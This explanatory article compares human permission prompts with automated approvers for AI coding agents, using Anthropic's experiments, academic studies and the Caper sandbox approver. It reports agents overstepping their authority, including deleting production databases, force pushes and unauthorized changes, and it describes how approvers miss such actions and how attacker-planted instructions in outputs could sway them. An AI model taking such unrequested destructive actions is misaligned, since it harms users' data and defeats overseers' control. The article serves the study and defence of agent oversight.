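Even an agent with narrow permissions can take a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong guest. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve such actions, which helps only if that person notices the wrong ones. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes that approver, and people would probably do better on their own systems than they did under the test conditions. In other tests, people did much better and automated approvers did much worse.

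### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

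The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the approver blocked 937. Anthropic also reported that the approver blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the approver allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
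| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Under these conditions, testers clicking through prompts added almost nothing to the approver. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the approver alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the approver blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the approver's misses were probably harder for people to spot too.

The testers' refusal rate also fell, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may also reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click without reading get there sooner. Anthropic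 doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the testers had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command to delete her own customers' bookings has a better reason to stop than someone paid to finish a session in a stranger's project. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

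The swapped command may also have favoured the approver, which compares each action with what the user asked for. A command inserted from outside probably had little to do with the task, while an agent's real mistakes usually look like part of it. A program that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic didn't report how many ordinary commands the testers and the approver refused in this study.

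### People who refused more often

Ting Yan (2026) reported a much higher refusal rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan, who had no company funding for the study, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

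The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused those seven actions 59.6% of the time. About 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many people would welcome that call, so some of these approvals are hard to count as failures.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the recipient or the amount. Participants made 18 decisions in about two and a half minutes, so they had little time to get tired. Their refusal rate suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention and that the wording and number of prompts may matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that a developer would catch 60% of dangerous commands at the end of a long day.

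Asking people to approve fewer actions didn't help by itself. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that went too far. They still approved 46.1% of those seven. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions, so a warning that explained the model's concern might have worked better.

Yan also had 35 people write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8%. That percentage isn't cleanly comparable with the other groups' because participants saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment. Still, choosing to be asked evidently doesn't ensure that people examine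 the request. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a team can't rely on its own impression that its approvals are working.

### What an approval rate can't tell you

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic treats this as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The experiment is better evidence because it included a command that everybody should have refused.

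*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. A harness that offers to stop asking after ten quick approvals could therefore turn a tired developer's habit into permanent approval.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the high rejection rate suggests that people read them. But people reject plans for many reasons. The hotel group's developer might reject one because it uses a library she dislikes, then approve a revised plan that drops a column the monthly report needs. Anthropic didn't report how many of the rejected plans contained anything dangerous.

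### When reading the prompt doesn't help

Some dangerous requests get past people who do read them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. In 80, the user had switched to a setting that approved everything. Some reports had both problems.

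*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the usual approval prompt in products today as a raw command on a single line. One of its examples is a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, a short and familiar command that runs whatever is in the script. Grigorev read his agent's message before the agent destroyed his course platform, and the Prisma command that wiped a live database looked like a comparison. Reading the same text more carefully might not have prevented either loss.

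An approval prompt could describe the consequences of an action. PocketOS's agent sent a request that named a volume only by its identifier. A more useful prompt would have stated that the volume belonged to production, held the reservations database, and could not be restored from the dashboard afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones, because a step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence.

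The harness would have to get these facts from the hosting provider or its own records. PocketOS's agent claimed it had expected to change only staging, so any description it wrote might have repeated that error in reassuring language.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database, and graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

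These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck (2026, *Running auto mode in production*) that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions include more of the work that could damage production, so they could contain more harm even if people reviewed every action well.

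The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. In an invented example, people use each mode for 10,000 sessions, and 10 sessions in each mode end in serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is about 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm across all sessions would answer the question much better.

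### How the automated approver decides

Anthropic described the approver's design in March 2026, when it ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code lets through read-only tools, edits inside the project folder, and actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. The approver never sees them.
2. For most other actions, the approver makes a quick decision to block or allow, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
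3. If the quick check flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons about whether the user authorized it. Its second answer decides.
4. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. An unattended run simply stops.

The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower one reduces this to 0.4%, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

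The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't argue the approver into a bad decision. It removes the results mainly because they may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

An approver that doesn't see query results can miss a dangerous command. If the hotel's developer asks her agent to delete the test bookings, the agent might see in the table that they have no payment attached and propose deleting every booking without a payment. That would include guests who pay on arrival. Their names may be in the query's output, but the approver doesn't see that output, so it has to infer from the command alone that the agent, not the developer, defined test bookings as those without a payment.

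### How often the approver misses

Anthropic tested the approver on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary sessions and on 52 real overeager actions. The approver wrongly blocked about 40 of the ordinary actions, or 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would have about two wrongly blocked, and it can usually find another way to do the work.

The approver missed 17% of the overeager actions, about nine of the 52. So few cases leave a wide range of plausible miss rates. A standard way to calculate that range, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate *p* that satisfies

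|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

The left side is the difference between the observed rate and a possible true rate, and the right side is how much the two would normally differ by chance in a sample of 52. Solving for *p* shows that, if the sample is representative, the approver could plausibly miss about 9% to 30% of overeager actions.

The sample may not be representative. Its 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so it excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

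In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, the approver took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the approver's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

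The approver should therefore do worst on requests that leave the scope open, and an independent test supports this. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 operations requests that had a clear goal but an unclear target, blast radius or risk. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Several of these researchers also worked on *Coding Agents Are Guessing*.

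Part of the problem was that 36.8% of changes were edits inside the project folder, which the approver doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested the spring 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the approver more information, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work before a command discards it.

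The approver blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands and about 83% of real overeager actions, but only about 30% of the unauthorized actions it checked in the ambiguous tasks. With rates this far apart, any single catch rate is close to meaningless. A developer who names the exact target of each request will probably get a catch rate nearer the top of that range.

### Running a command before judging it

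An approver that reads only the command can't know what a script will do. Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper that runs the command first, in a copy it can throw away. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes a command, and Caper takes a snapshot of the container it works in, an isolated environment holding the project.
2. Caper runs the command there with the network switched off. It records which files the command reads and changes, what connections it attempts, and what it prints. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
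3. Software condenses the record into a short report, typically less than a kilobyte. The report includes the actual changes to small text files, and it notes whether the command read any passwords or keys.
4. A second model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model allows them, Caper keeps the changed copy and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

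In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command would also drop three tables, which wasn't stated in the request or the command. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command as likely data loss without a backup. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database, and ran only the script it needed, which left the three tables intact.

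Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on the shell-only tasks from SABER, the benchmark of hazardous workspaces. They also made 102 tasks that hide a harmful step inside a tool. Each has a safe version in which the same command does no harm, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

| System | What it bases its decision on | Harm on SABER | Harm when a tool hides it | Safe twins blocked |
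|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | Rules, plus a model for unclear commands | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | The request, history and command | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | The request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | The agent reviews its own file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
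| Claude Code auto mode | Rules, then the two-stage approver | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | Observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard's perfect score on the safe twins means little, because it blocked none of the dangerous versions either.

The fairest comparison with auto mode comes from a separate run inside Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in approver with Caper and kept the same models. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, and from 62.7% to 6.9% when a tool hid the harm. Both approvers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

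Observing a command's effects mattered more than approving commands strictly. Without the report, Caper's approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it first predicted the effects from the command and the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With observed effects, it blocked one of the 102 safe twins.

Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks themselves, and those tasks suit a system that watches what commands do. The SABER result is more independent, though they also corrected its scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper still did best, at 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode. However, the agent completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), partly because it gave up or stopped to ask more often.

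Caper's advantage over auto mode also disappears in SABER tasks that risk destroying data, the category closest to the incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. These tasks ended in harm 14.3% of the time with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task.

### Effects that leave the copy

Caper can restore its own copy, but it can't recall an email or restore a database on someone else's server. If a command reaches an outside service during the trial run, the effect happens before the approver sees it. Caper therefore switches off the network and reports only that the command tried to connect.

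At PocketOS, Caper would have reported an attempt to contact Railway. That might have been enough reason to block it, since the agent was supposed to be fixing a credential problem in staging. But the trial run couldn't have shown that the request would delete the reservations database, because only Railway's servers could carry out the deletion.

The hotel group could avoid this problem for its migration by loading last night's backup into the disposable copy. The trial would then show that the new rule fails on eleven double bookings, and somebody could decide how to handle them before anything changed in production. The real migration would run on newer data, though, which might include a twelfth double booking. A trial on a copy doesn't help much with a refund, where the main question is whether the guest should get the money.

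### Keeping people at every consequential step

Defenders of human approval can accept Anthropic's numbers and still argue that approval could work when prompts are rare. In the experiment, testers answered a long series of prompts about work that wasn't theirs. If a team requires approval only for deploys, payments, customer messages and account changes, each prompt can stand out. Anthropic earlier estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would produce about four prompts for irreversible actions, far fewer than the 50 after which testers caught almost nothing.

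A person can also know things that an automated approver doesn't see. The hotel manager knows that the front desk uses `bookings_test` to train new staff, and that a guest rang yesterday to cancel. An automated approver may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on similar models.

Customers Anthropic chose to feature still work this way for some tasks. Besides Kunsman's production work, Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reviews each comment Claude writes on other people's pull requests. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages.

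Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves also supports this position. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. This advice is compatible with the low catch rate of 13.6% if the reviewer sees few prompts and knows the system, but none of these studies tested that combination on production changes. The case for it rests on plausible reasoning and Yan's short simulation, in which people still approved four in ten of the actions they should arguably have refused.

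### Letting automated approvers decide

The case for an automated approver is strong for routine commands, because it doesn't tire and checks the five-hundredth command as carefully as the first. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning, whereas an agent that needed human approval at each step would have stalled overnight.

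A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting with permission prompts bypassed. For those sessions, an approver that misses 17% of overeager actions is a clear improvement, because the realistic alternative was running without the prompts.

Willison accepts that an automated approver is better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic likewise writes of its own defences that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and says it has put the most engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach.

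A miss rate that is acceptable for a test folder may be unacceptable for a payment account. If an agent oversteps its authority on the live bookings database once a month and the approver misses 17% of these actions, the hotel can expect about two to get through each year. At the 70.3% miss rate for ambiguous requests, it can expect more than eight.

### Asking rarely and showing the whole plan

Some products ask a person to approve a plan as a whole instead of its individual steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the coding agent Devin as an example. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project before changing anything.

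For the double bookings, the plan might read, "Cancel these eleven bookings, email these eleven guests, and refund €2,640 to their original cards." The manager can compare that with what she knows, so she would notice a twelfth name or a total of €26,400 much more easily than one wrong character in the fourteenth of thirty-three commands.

However, an approval given at the start can't cover what the agent discovers later. The hotel's developer asked for a code fix, and nobody knew about the eleven double bookings until the migration failed. Grigorev approved a sensible plan to delete only duplicate resources, but the danger arose afterwards, when the agent loaded an old state file.

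A check therefore has to compare each later action with the approved plan and ask the person again when the two differ. Ordinary code can do this when the plan is a list of bookings and a refund total. For less exact plans, an automated approver would have to decide whether a user's general words cover a specific action, which is already its hardest task.

There is little direct evidence that plan approval catches dangerous actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but none of these studies hid a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people found it. Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they received fewer prompts. A useful experiment would repeat Anthropic's design with developers working on their own systems, putting the dangerous command in a plan for half of them and in a series of prompts for the rest.
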